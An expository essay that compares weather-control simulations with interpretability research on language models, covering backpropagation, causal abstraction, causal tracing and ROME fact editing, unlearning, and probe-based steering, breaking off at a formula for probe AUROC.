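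The pushes had to be in the right direction, since random pushes didn't work. Their size mattered less, though pushes of 0.02 were mostly too weak and very large ones did harm when the controller applied them at the wrong time. Small pushes in response to a false alarm did no damage, and many small pushes together helped even when each one alone failed to prevent a crossing. The 3% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. In successful runs with pushes of 0.05 on all three variables, each push was about 9% of the distance the system moved in a step, and during an alert the controller pushed at seven steps out of every eight.

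Pushing z alone is enough to control the system, even though measuring z alone is not enough to track it. Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, presents this as a paradox, because control and data assimilation are mathematically two sides of the same problem. Part of the reason is that the equations stay the same when x and y both change sign. Every path in one wing therefore has a mirror image in the other with identical values of z, so measuring z doesn't show which wing the system is in. A variable can thus be a good place to push even when measuring it reveals very little about what the system is doing.

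### From three equations to a simulated typhoon

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used another, larger set of Lorenz's equations and avoided extreme values with small pushes, even though the controller had measurements of only part of the system. Nagai and colleagues returned to the three equations with a different controller. At each step it calculated the pushes that minimised a penalty over the whole forecast, applied only the first, and recalculated. This controller did better than Miyoshi and Sun's rule when forecasts were short and pushes had to be small, as they would be in controlling real weather.

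A typhoon is much harder to control. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulated one in a weather model with grid points 5 kilometres apart. They made 101 versions of the storm with slightly different humidity, picked one at random to stand in for the real storm, and gave the controller the other 100 as its ensemble. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller forecast the next hour and then chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, aiming for a higher central pressure, which means a weaker storm.

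The controller created dry patches about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. The drier air weakened the thunderstorms in the eyewall, which released less heat. Removing less than 1% of the water vapour raised the central pressure by about 3 hectopascals and slowed the wind by about 5 metres per second (University of Tokyo, 2026). Each hour's intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas a proposal to cool the ocean surface needed about 100,000. When Sawada and colleagues restricted the controller to the very few most promising grid points, the storm did not weaken.

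The change of less than 1% amounts to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50% over each patch, and the patch moves every hour. Sawada and colleagues mention films of surfactant on the water, which can cut evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but they don't claim that cyclones are controllable. Their simulation also made control easier than it would be in reality. The controller used the same weather model that produced the simulated weather, and it measured wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point, which no real observing network does. They tried the method on a single storm and left its success rate for later work.

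Other groups have made similar calculations. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), Japan has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. JST's *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains* (2026) describes a project in this programme in which researchers calculated repeated pushes meant to reduce the rain at one location in a simulation to 90% of its uncontrolled amount.

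### Which limit binds

Today, the main limit on weakening a real typhoon is how large an intervention people can make, not their knowledge of the equations. Sawada and colleagues' controller had the correct equations, excellent measurements and a plan that would have worked, but the plan required a larger intervention than anyone can make.

This limit depends on the others, though. An earlier push can be smaller, because its effect has longer to grow. How early a push can usefully come depends on how far ahead forecasts are accurate enough to choose its direction, which depends on measurement and on how fast errors grow. Better forecasts would therefore let a weather controller use smaller machinery. Sawada and colleagues forecast only an hour ahead, which leaves little time for growth and may be one reason their pushes were so large.

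*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) measured how quickly a calculated adjustment becomes unreliable as the run gets longer. It started a simulated warmer climate from twelve weather states and, for each one, calculated which way to adjust an intervention in five bands. Treated as arrows, the adjustment from one state and the average of all twelve were 5.5 degrees apart for a 7-day run, 9 degrees for 14 days and 41 degrees for 28 days. A step that is 41 degrees off loses about a quarter of the achievable improvement. At 28 days, eight of the twelve states also gave the wrong sign for at least one band, so following them would have meant turning the intervention down where it should have gone up.

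### The same calculation in both fields

Choosing a push requires knowing how the outcome depends on each number in the starting state. A weather model has many millions of these numbers, so changing each one in turn and rerunning the forecast would take millions of runs. One run of the forecast and one pass backwards through it are enough to calculate how the outcome depends on all of them.

Take a model with two starting numbers, p and q, and a single step:

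u = p + 2q

v = 3q

Suppose the outcome that matters is J = 4u − v. Working backwards, J rises by 4 for each unit of u and falls by 1 for each unit of v. Since p affects only u, J rises by 4 × 1 = 4 for each unit of p. Since q affects both, J rises by 4 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 5 for each unit of q. Raising J by 10 therefore takes an increase of 2 in q. For a forecast of many steps, the same procedure gives

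∂J/∂x₀ = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … Mₙᵀ ∂J/∂xₙ

where x₀ is the starting state, xₙ the final one, and each matrix Mₖ lists how the numbers after step k depend on the numbers before it. The small T means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped, because the calculation runs backwards, from Mₙ to M₁.

Meteorologists call a program that does this an adjoint model. In machine learning the same calculation is backpropagation, which is used in training to work out how to adjust a network's weights. The layers of a network take the place of the time steps of a forecast. Conventional weather models need a separate adjoint program, which takes a lot of work to develop. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) instead used FuXi, a neural network that forecasts weather, and standard neural network software computed the derivatives automatically.

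The two fields have begun to share methods. Nagai and colleagues found their pushes for Lorenz's equations by treating each time step as a layer and backpropagating through the layers. Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama (2026), in *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model*, did something similar for Typhoon Jebi, which formed in 2018. Instead of adjusting weights for fixed inputs, as in training a network, they held a climate model's weights fixed and adjusted the input, the temperature of the lower atmosphere, until the forecast moved towards the pattern they wanted. Making the same change in the real atmosphere would mean warming and cooling air over the Pacific.

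### A system that anyone can rerun

In a neural network, carrying out the plan takes one line of code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights and design completely, can observe it exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point. They compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. (In practice, parallel hardware can introduce tiny rounding differences, and a language model normally picks its words partly at random, but a researcher can switch off the randomness.)

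Stormfury's worst problem was that its researchers could not rerun a hurricane to see whether it would have changed without seeding. A researcher who suspects that some activation makes a model refuse a request can run the prompt, run it again with only that activation changed, and attribute any difference to the change.

Neural networks can also be sensitive to small changes. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so one different word near the start of an answer can change the rest, and the effect of a small change on a long text may be hard to predict. But a researcher can run the model as often as necessary to see what happens.

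Knowing all the equations makes it possible to control a network without explaining it. Suppose a researcher wants the network to answer "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Chicago. Backpropagation gives the effect of a small change in each activation in some layer on the probability of "Austin". The researcher moves the activations a little in the direction that raises this probability, runs the network again, and repeats the process until the network answers "Austin". The result is a list of numbers to add at that layer. The researcher doesn't need to know whether these numbers have anything to do with Texas, and they may well not. Searching over many prompts at once gives a general way of steering the model, and searching over the weights instead of the activations amounts to retraining.

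The search finds whatever satisfies the stated goal on the prompts it covers. A calculation of this kind would be a major achievement for weather, but it is easy for a network, where the hard part is stating a goal that includes everything the researcher cares about.

### People who have no access to the weights

Most people use a language model through a website or a paid interface and never see its weights, so they can't calculate derivatives or overwrite activations. They can change the prompt and read the answer, and some interfaces also show the probabilities of a few likely next words. They can still try many prompts and keep the ones that work, but they learn much less from each trial than they would from a backward pass.

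Their position is a little like a meteorologist's, since they see only part of the system and can push it only in a few places. Unlike meteorologists, they can ask the same question again, though the company that runs the model may replace it with a new version. An explanation that names an activation to change is of no direct use to them, but it could help indirectly, for example by suggesting what kind of prompt would have the same effect. By contrast, anyone who downloads a model with published weights can examine and change it as fully as its developer can.

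### A sum that the network never stores

If researchers can already read, write and search everything in a neural network, it isn't obvious what an explanation would add. Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach this question using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying any machine that processes information. The computational level is the problem the machine solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is how it physically carries out that procedure. A neural network's implementation is a series of matrix multiplications, about which researchers know essentially everything. They lack this knowledge of the other two levels, where the variables are things like "the state that the city is in". Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these variables to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could look for them.

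A very small network shows why the level matters. It takes three numbers and gives two outputs:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃

For the input (1, 2, 4), the outputs are 7 and −1. A person would naturally describe this network as adding the first two inputs to get a sum S, then outputting S plus the third input and S minus the third input. The description is correct, but no part of the network contains S.

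Suppose someone wants the network to behave as if S were 10 instead of 3, with the third input, x₃, still 4. The outputs should then be 10 + 4 = 14 and 10 − 4 = 6. If the person changes only h₁, to 14, the outputs become 14 and −1. No value of S can produce that pair while x₃ is 4, because the outputs would have to differ by 2x₃ = 8, and these differ by 15.

| Change | h₁ | h₂ | S that fits | x₃ that fits |
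|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Set S to 10 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Set h₁ alone to 14 | 14 | −1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Anything that reads these outputs would get the values for a sum of 6.5 and a third input of 7.5. The person meant to change only one of these quantities but changed both, and neither has the intended value. A search that aimed only to make h₁ equal 14 could stop here and report success.

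The rule from the explanation is to add the same amount to both outputs, here 7. Someone without the explanation could get the right answer for this case by running the network on (3, 7, 4) and copying the result, (14, 6). But the copied result would be wrong for any other third input, while the rule works for all of them. Full access to the network therefore lets a person set h₁ and h₂, and the explanation lets them also set S, the variable they had in mind.

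### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a precise version of this idea, called causal abstraction, to the study of neural networks in 2021. A causal abstraction is a simple model whose variables respond to interventions exactly as the corresponding parts of the network do.

Call the network N and the simple model H. Each variable V in H needs a matching part of the network, together with a function that converts the values in that part into a value of V. Write τ for all these conversion functions taken together. Then H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input b and every permitted intervention n on the matched parts,

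τ(N with input b, under do(n)) = H with input τ(b), under do(τ(n))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms (left) must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the simple model (right). Interventions may only set a matched part to values that have a translation.

The part that matches a variable can be a direction in the space of activations, rather than a single activation or a group of them. In the network above, S is half of h₁ + h₂, and x₃ is half of h₁ − h₂. S therefore corresponds to a direction along which h₁ and h₂ increase equally, and moving along it doesn't change x₃. Later versions of the method search for directions like this.

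Researchers test a proposed abstraction with a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the activations of the part that supposedly holds V into a run on another input, the base. In the simple model, they run the base input with V set to the value it had on the source. If the network and the simple model give the same output, the abstraction passes for that pair of inputs.

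Let the base input be (1, 2, 4) and the source input be (3, 7, 1). The source gives outputs of 11 and 9, and its sum S is 10. The simple model, with S set to 10 on the base input, predicts 14 and 6. Swapping S in the network means taking half of h₁ + h₂ from the source, which is 10, and half of h₁ − h₂ from the base, which is 4. Recombining them gives 10 + 4 = 14 and 10 − 4 = 6, so the test passes. If the hypothesis is instead that h₁ alone holds S, the swap copies 11 into h₁, the outputs are 11 and −1, and the test fails.

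Strictly, an abstraction has to pass for every pair of inputs. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample, so they usually report the share of pairs that pass. A high share is evidence that the abstraction is approximately right for inputs like those. The result also depends on how complicated the conversion functions are allowed to be. If τ could be any function, it could do the whole calculation itself, and we would learn little about the network from a match. This is one reason researchers prefer simple conversions such as directions.

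Observation alone can fail to rule out a wrong account here too, as it did with the equations for A, B and C. If the third input were 4 in every collected example, a rival account in which the network subtracts 8 from h₁ to get h₂ would fit perfectly. Setting h₁ to 14 shows that this account is wrong, because h₂ stays at −1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that the intermediate steps of an explanation closely match the network's activations on a chosen body of data. The rival account would meet this standard on these data, even though the standard is stricter than matching outputs.

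### Evidence for one kind of claim and not another

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many claims about networks go wrong in this way because researchers have evidence for one kind of causal claim and state another. They use the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. The first two, associational and interventional, match his distinction between watching a variable and setting it. The third, counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

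The main example is refusal, in which a language model declines to answer a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from one layer's activations doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer could cause both. If overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate, that still doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will hold up against new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim would be that, for one prompt to which the model gave a harmful answer, a specific change to the activations would have made it refuse. Even that claim wouldn't extend to other prompts without a model of how the network's parts fit together.

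If steering a model by adding a vector makes it more polite, and adding more of the vector makes it more polite still, the researcher has what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. More evidence is needed to show that the model represents politeness by that vector, as researchers often claim, because the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether the vector works on other kinds of text, whether it affects only the behaviour in question, and ideally whether it fits into a causal abstraction.

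Joshi and colleagues also coded 186 claims from 50 papers to estimate how common the mismatch is. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support. This was a pilot study, and the coders judged a claim's strength mostly by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Joshi and colleagues concede that these verbs may just be the habits of the field, so the figure is a better measure of loose wording than of mistaken results.

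They are less convincing when they describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That is a serious problem in medicine, because no doctor can both treat and not treat the same patient. But a researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice, and so can test whether setting a particular activation to a particular value would have made the model refuse. Their point holds better for claims about concepts. Whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful depends on which activations amount to recognising harm, and rerunning the prompt doesn't settle that by itself. Setting S in a network that only has h₁ and h₂ raises the same difficulty.

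Neel Nanda and colleagues have defended a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable proxy task for the real goal and judge a method by how well it does on that task, whether or not it explains anything. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well there but fail on the real goal. The reply is fair, but a pragmatist could answer that wider testing also rules out such explanations, and that a method that has worked on many varied prompts deserves some trust. The two sides disagree most about situations that nobody can test in advance, such as jailbreaks that don't exist yet.

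How exact an explanation must be also depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that detection requires the least detail, because a probe can separate two classes even if the variables it reads are blends of the real ones. Steering requires the right group of directions for a concept, though the directions within the group may be mixed together. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables themselves.

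## Locating a behaviour and choosing where to edit it

The most direct tests of whether an explanation shows where to make a change involve editing single facts. Suppose a language model has learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle. If someone can find the layer that supplies "Seattle", that layer seems the obvious place to overwrite the fact. Anyone with the weights can already edit every layer, so these experiments test whether the explanation helps choose the right one.

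### How causal tracing finds a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022, together with the editing method ROME. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that damages an input and then repairs the computation one piece at a time. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves all the activations.
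2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one token and one layer with the saved clean values. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

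effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If restoring one layer raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries the information. A single layer contributes little, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes the typical map, averaged over many facts, as having two sites. The late site is in the upper layers, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The early site is mainly in the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues took this early site to be where the model recalls the fact.

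### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first turns the residual stream at one token into a vector k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into the value v = Wk, which the block adds to the stream. ROME treats this mapping from key to value as a lookup table, in which the key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries facts about it.

To make the model answer "Paris", ROME first reads the key at the last token of "Space Needle" in a chosen layer. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer writes v* instead of v. Finally, it changes W so that the old key produces the new value. The simplest change that does this is

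W_new = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives v + (v* − v) = v*, as intended. The edit also changes the output for any other subject whose key has a nonzero dot product with k. If k is (1, 2), a subject with the key (2, −1) is unaffected, because the dot product is 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. A subject with the key (1, 1) gets 3/5 of the change. ROME's full formula also uses statistics on the keys of other subjects, which limits this spillover.

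The procedure works at any layer, so it can't determine which one to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, they picked layer 6 based on the averaged effects.

### Where tracing pointed and where edits worked

Averaging tracing results over many facts can hide large differences between them. When Hase and colleagues traced individual facts in GPT-J, many appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could rewrite them by editing layers 4 to 9. They therefore asked whether editing a fact works better at the layers where tracing locates it.

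Hase and colleagues took a tenth of CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built to test edits, and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they measured the causal tracing effect at each layer, then used ROME to insert a false answer, editing one layer at a time at nine depths. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

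If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have scored higher where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was −0.13, so edits scored slightly lower where the effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit scores the choice of layer and the tracing effect could explain. The layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing once the layer was known.

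Most of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Because nearly all of those edits succeeded, tracing had little left to predict. But tracing also added little where there was more left to explain. For edits' effect on paraphrases of the prompt, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing raised this to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues replaced ROME with fine-tuning of a single layer, tracing raised the explained share from 75.6% to 75.8%.

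They also considered whether most facts are spread so widely that any layer holds part of them. For the 74 of the 652 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, tracing raised the explained share only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

### Four other versions of the task

Causal tracing restores a true answer, which is a different task from inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing. They ran each with ROME, with MEMIT (a successor that spreads the change over several layers), and with fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

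| Task | What the edit should achieve | Most that tracing added to the explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | The model answers "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | The model gives the answer it gave when noise hid the name | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | "Spain" becomes unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | "Spain" becomes more likely | 1.1 points |
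| Fact Forcing | The model answers "Spain" even when noise hides the name | 3.2 points |

The Fact Erasure result is the most surprising, since knowing where a network stores a fact should help someone delete it. Tracing did best on Fact Forcing, which has little practical use but copies the tracing set-up. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

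Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. This makes sense given the residual stream, because a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what other layers wrote. But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that the point where information enters the stream should matter.

They credit causal tracing with helping to show that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where information travels while the model answers, which is a different question from where a change would best alter the answer. They note that their study covered only short English prompts about simple facts, two models (the larger was GPT-J), and a particular set of methods.

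### Newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021, and later work supports a more careful version of the finding. Park and Jo compared ordinary language models of 7 to 8 billion weights, including LLaMA-3, with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. They traced the same early site in both kinds, and edits also worked best at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results. Causal tracing thus identifies a good region for editing on average, which is compatible with the result on individual facts.

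One reason tracing fails for individual facts may be that its result depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring knowledge in transformers, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", the trace pointed to layer 16. With "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", it pointed to layer 12, and a third wording gave layer 20. These are only a few examples, but someone who wants to edit a single layer needs one location per fact, and the fact presumably stays in the same place when the prompt changes.

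### Facts planted in a known place

If causal tracing is merely inaccurate, a perfect localization method might still show where to edit. Researchers have tested this by inserting knowledge into weights they chose in advance.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained a model on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then trained it on the rest, changing only a randomly chosen 10% of the value vectors, the parts of an MLP block that hold what it writes into the residual stream. They therefore knew exactly which weights had learned the remaining answers.

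Next they tried to make the model forget those answers by changing either the weights that had learned them or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the right weights was not reliably better at removing the answers while keeping the rest of what the model knew. Every difference was small enough to be chance (all p-values were above 0.3), and sometimes changing the wrong weights worked slightly better. They also trained the MLP blocks to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the answers, and training the wrong weights achieved this about as well as training the right ones.

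Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B. Their localization score identified the storage site almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the storage site was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts. For 35 of the 36, making the change in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, worked better. As in the GPT-J result, one place was better for nearly every fact, and knowing where a particular fact was stored didn't help.

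These experiments measured how well a model forgot, but Lee and colleagues' scores didn't cover whether someone could bring the knowledge back. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA*. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5% of the maskable weights assigned to that group, and the groups to be forgotten shared none of their assigned weights with the groups to be kept.

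SimNPO, a leading unlearning method, suppressed the email addresses nearly as well as a method that Boglioni and colleagues had given the location of the relevant weights. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 on a measure of how selectively a method changes weights, where 0.5 means indiscriminately, while the informed method scored 0.915. The researchers then trained the models on a separate set of personal data and asked up to 200 times about each of 100 people whom the models were supposed to have forgotten. Models edited with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but they leaked phone and licence numbers about as often as models edited with SimNPO.

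The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the informed method also used a different training objective. But Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found a similar result without planting anything. They identified vectors in the weights of two open models that seemed to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Directly disabling the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models harder to attack.

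The location of an edit may therefore matter more for whether the change lasts than for its immediate effect on the output, since edits in many places can hide an answer but edits in fewer places can remove it. Localising knowledge after training may also be unrealistic. Boglioni and colleagues note that models may spread what they memorise across many weights, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

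### What a successful edit proves

Researchers also often edit the place where they located a behaviour and, if the behaviour changes, take this as confirmation that they located it correctly. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show how weak that evidence can be.

They started from an existing method for making a model more truthful. Each attention block in a model contains heads that work in parallel, each carrying its own information between words. Alpaca-7B, the model they used, has 1,024 heads in total. The method trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads whose probes do this best, and steers those heads towards truth. Steering 16 randomly chosen heads in the same way worked much worse, and chance would very rarely produce so large a gap (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the selected heads looked special.

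But the same activations had determined both which heads to pick and how to steer them. A head with a poor probe would also get a poor steering vector, so steering the random heads may have failed because the edit was bad. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at a given set of heads by training a small adjustment on pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 selected heads, this edit did about as well as fine-tuning that could adjust every head, and it often did just as well at the 16 random heads.

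Of 24 randomly chosen single heads tested, five worked as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe.

How strongly a successful edit supports an explanation depends on how often the edit would succeed if the explanation were false. Suppose one head controlled truthfulness, and the best edit there always worked. Edits also worked at 5 of 24 random heads, so success would be only 24/5 = 4.8 times as likely at the true head as at a random one, which is weak support for any particular head when there are 1,024 to choose from. When 16 heads are edited at a time, success is about as likely whether or not the explanation is true, so it is hardly evidence for the explanation.

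Wang and Veitch conclude more broadly that edits alone can't show where a behaviour is located. This follows most clearly for optimised edits, because they can add a behaviour to a part of the network that had no role in it.

Few studies that use editing as confirmation have compared the edit with equally good edits at random places, though this is a simple safeguard.

Copying activations from another run seems safer, since the network produced those values itself. Wang and Veitch cite a 2023 result by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed that this can also mislead when researchers copy only one direction in the activations. The copied values can work through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A network with three internal numbers shows how:

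h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y always equals the input x, and h₃ alone carries x to the output. No later step uses h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero in ordinary runs. Suppose a researcher thinks the network carries x in the average of h₁ and h₂. To test this, the researcher takes a run with x = 1 and swaps in the average from a run with x = 5, leaving the difference between h₁ and h₂ unchanged. The average rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts, although the hypothesis is false. Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero in an ordinary run would expose the error, because the output wouldn't change.

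In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments had trained and tested the directions. The toy case remains possible even if they are right. The dispute is over how often it happens in trained networks and how to recognise it.

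### Choosing the site by the mechanism of recall

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits at the sites it picks often did no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to tracing favouring parts with a large effect on the output. Earlier research had suggested that when a model recalls a fact, some MLP layers first look up the subject and add its attributes to the stream, and later parts then extract the attribute the question asks for. Changing the extraction stage may hide a fact but leave it in the stream, where a different question could still retrieve it.

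Guo and colleagues therefore edited only the lookup layers. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they found these layers by training probes at each depth to see where the sport became readable. For CounterFact, they first identified the parts that act directly on the answer, then the MLP layers that feed them. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they fine-tuned each set of parts so that the model gave new answers. They kept the number of trainable weights equal across most of the methods they compared.

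The edits to the lookup layers carried over better to new kinds of question. When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of individual athletes and asked about them in multiple-choice form, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. To see whether the edits could be undone, they also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by tracing.

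The relearning result comes from a single task. On the others, the old answers came back either too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts of the network the researchers had edited. When they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most editing sites performed about equally well. But they compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen MLP layers and with all the MLP layers together, so the lookup layers' advantage didn't come simply from editing MLPs.

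Independent checks are scarce and their results are mixed. Qian and colleagues tested a selection method that they credit partly to Guo and colleagues, but they did not repeat the original experiment. On questions about fictitious authors, choosing weights at random worked better than this method and six of the eight others drawn from localization or attribution. On the LACUNA data, with a different unlearning objective, the same method did better than the one Qian and colleagues designed.

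### Localization or understanding

Hase and colleagues concluded that a better mechanistic understanding of a model may not always show how to change it, but their experiments tested only localization. A causal trace locates information in a model without describing what a layer does with it or how later layers would respond to a change. Someone who understood the mechanism well enough to predict the effects of changing it would know that an edit at layer 6 can override a fact at layer 18.

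This defence is more convincing when knowledge of the mechanism leads to a prediction in advance, as when Guo and colleagues' account of the two stages implied that edits to the lookup stage should be harder to undo.

In another example, Park and Jo's edits succeeded when the new answer was one token long, but in the masked diffusion models they failed more often as answers got longer, even though the location was right. The researchers traced the failures to the search for the new value, which had assumed that every position in the answer was blank. A diffusion model fills in a few tokens at a time, so it soon has to continue from partly filled answers, which the search had not covered. Including such answers in the search restored much of the lost performance. The fix required knowing how the model generates an answer, which finding the right location would not have shown.

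Even a complete account of how a network recalls a fact might not identify the best place to change it, because that also depends on the method of change. Qian and colleagues selected the most promising weights separately for two similar unlearning objectives, and only about one in seven of the weights on either list was on both. Their own method does not use the fact's location. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of the planned update on each group of weights, then scores each group by the predicted forgetting minus the predicted damage to other knowledge. Like other gradient searches, it needs no explanation of the mechanism, and it covers only the kinds of damage that they thought to measure.

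## Reading a concept from a network and steering with it

Steering a network requires choosing a direction as well as a place, because the vector added to the activations determines which concept changes. Many steering methods take this vector from a linear probe. A linear probe detects a concept by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, so its weights are a direction in the space of activations. For example, adding the weights of a probe that can tell texts about Texas from other texts is meant to make the network treat any text as if it were about Texas. But the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the direction in which the activations for texts with and without the concept differ.

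### What a probe's weights are for

Suppose the activations at some layer have just two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. They average (0, 0) on texts without the concept and (1, 0) on texts with it, so the difference of means is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. The within-class covariance matrix Σ therefore has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere.

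A probe with weights w gives a text with activations h the score wᵀh. It works well if the average scores of the two groups lie far apart compared with the spread of scores inside each group, so the best weights maximise

(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must point along Δμ, which gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

In the example, w is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away from Δμ. (To check, multiplying (1, −0.9) by Σ gives (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0), which does point along Δμ.)

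The weight on x₂ is −0.9, even though the two groups don't differ in x₂, because x₂ shows how much of x₁ is noise. Among texts with x₂ = 2, the average x₁ is 1.8 without the concept and 2.8 with it, and subtracting 0.9 × 2 leaves 0 or 1. People weigh a cat the same way, by weighing themselves holding it and subtracting their own weight. Just as making the person lighter would not make the cat heavier, lowering x₂ would not add the concept.

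Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

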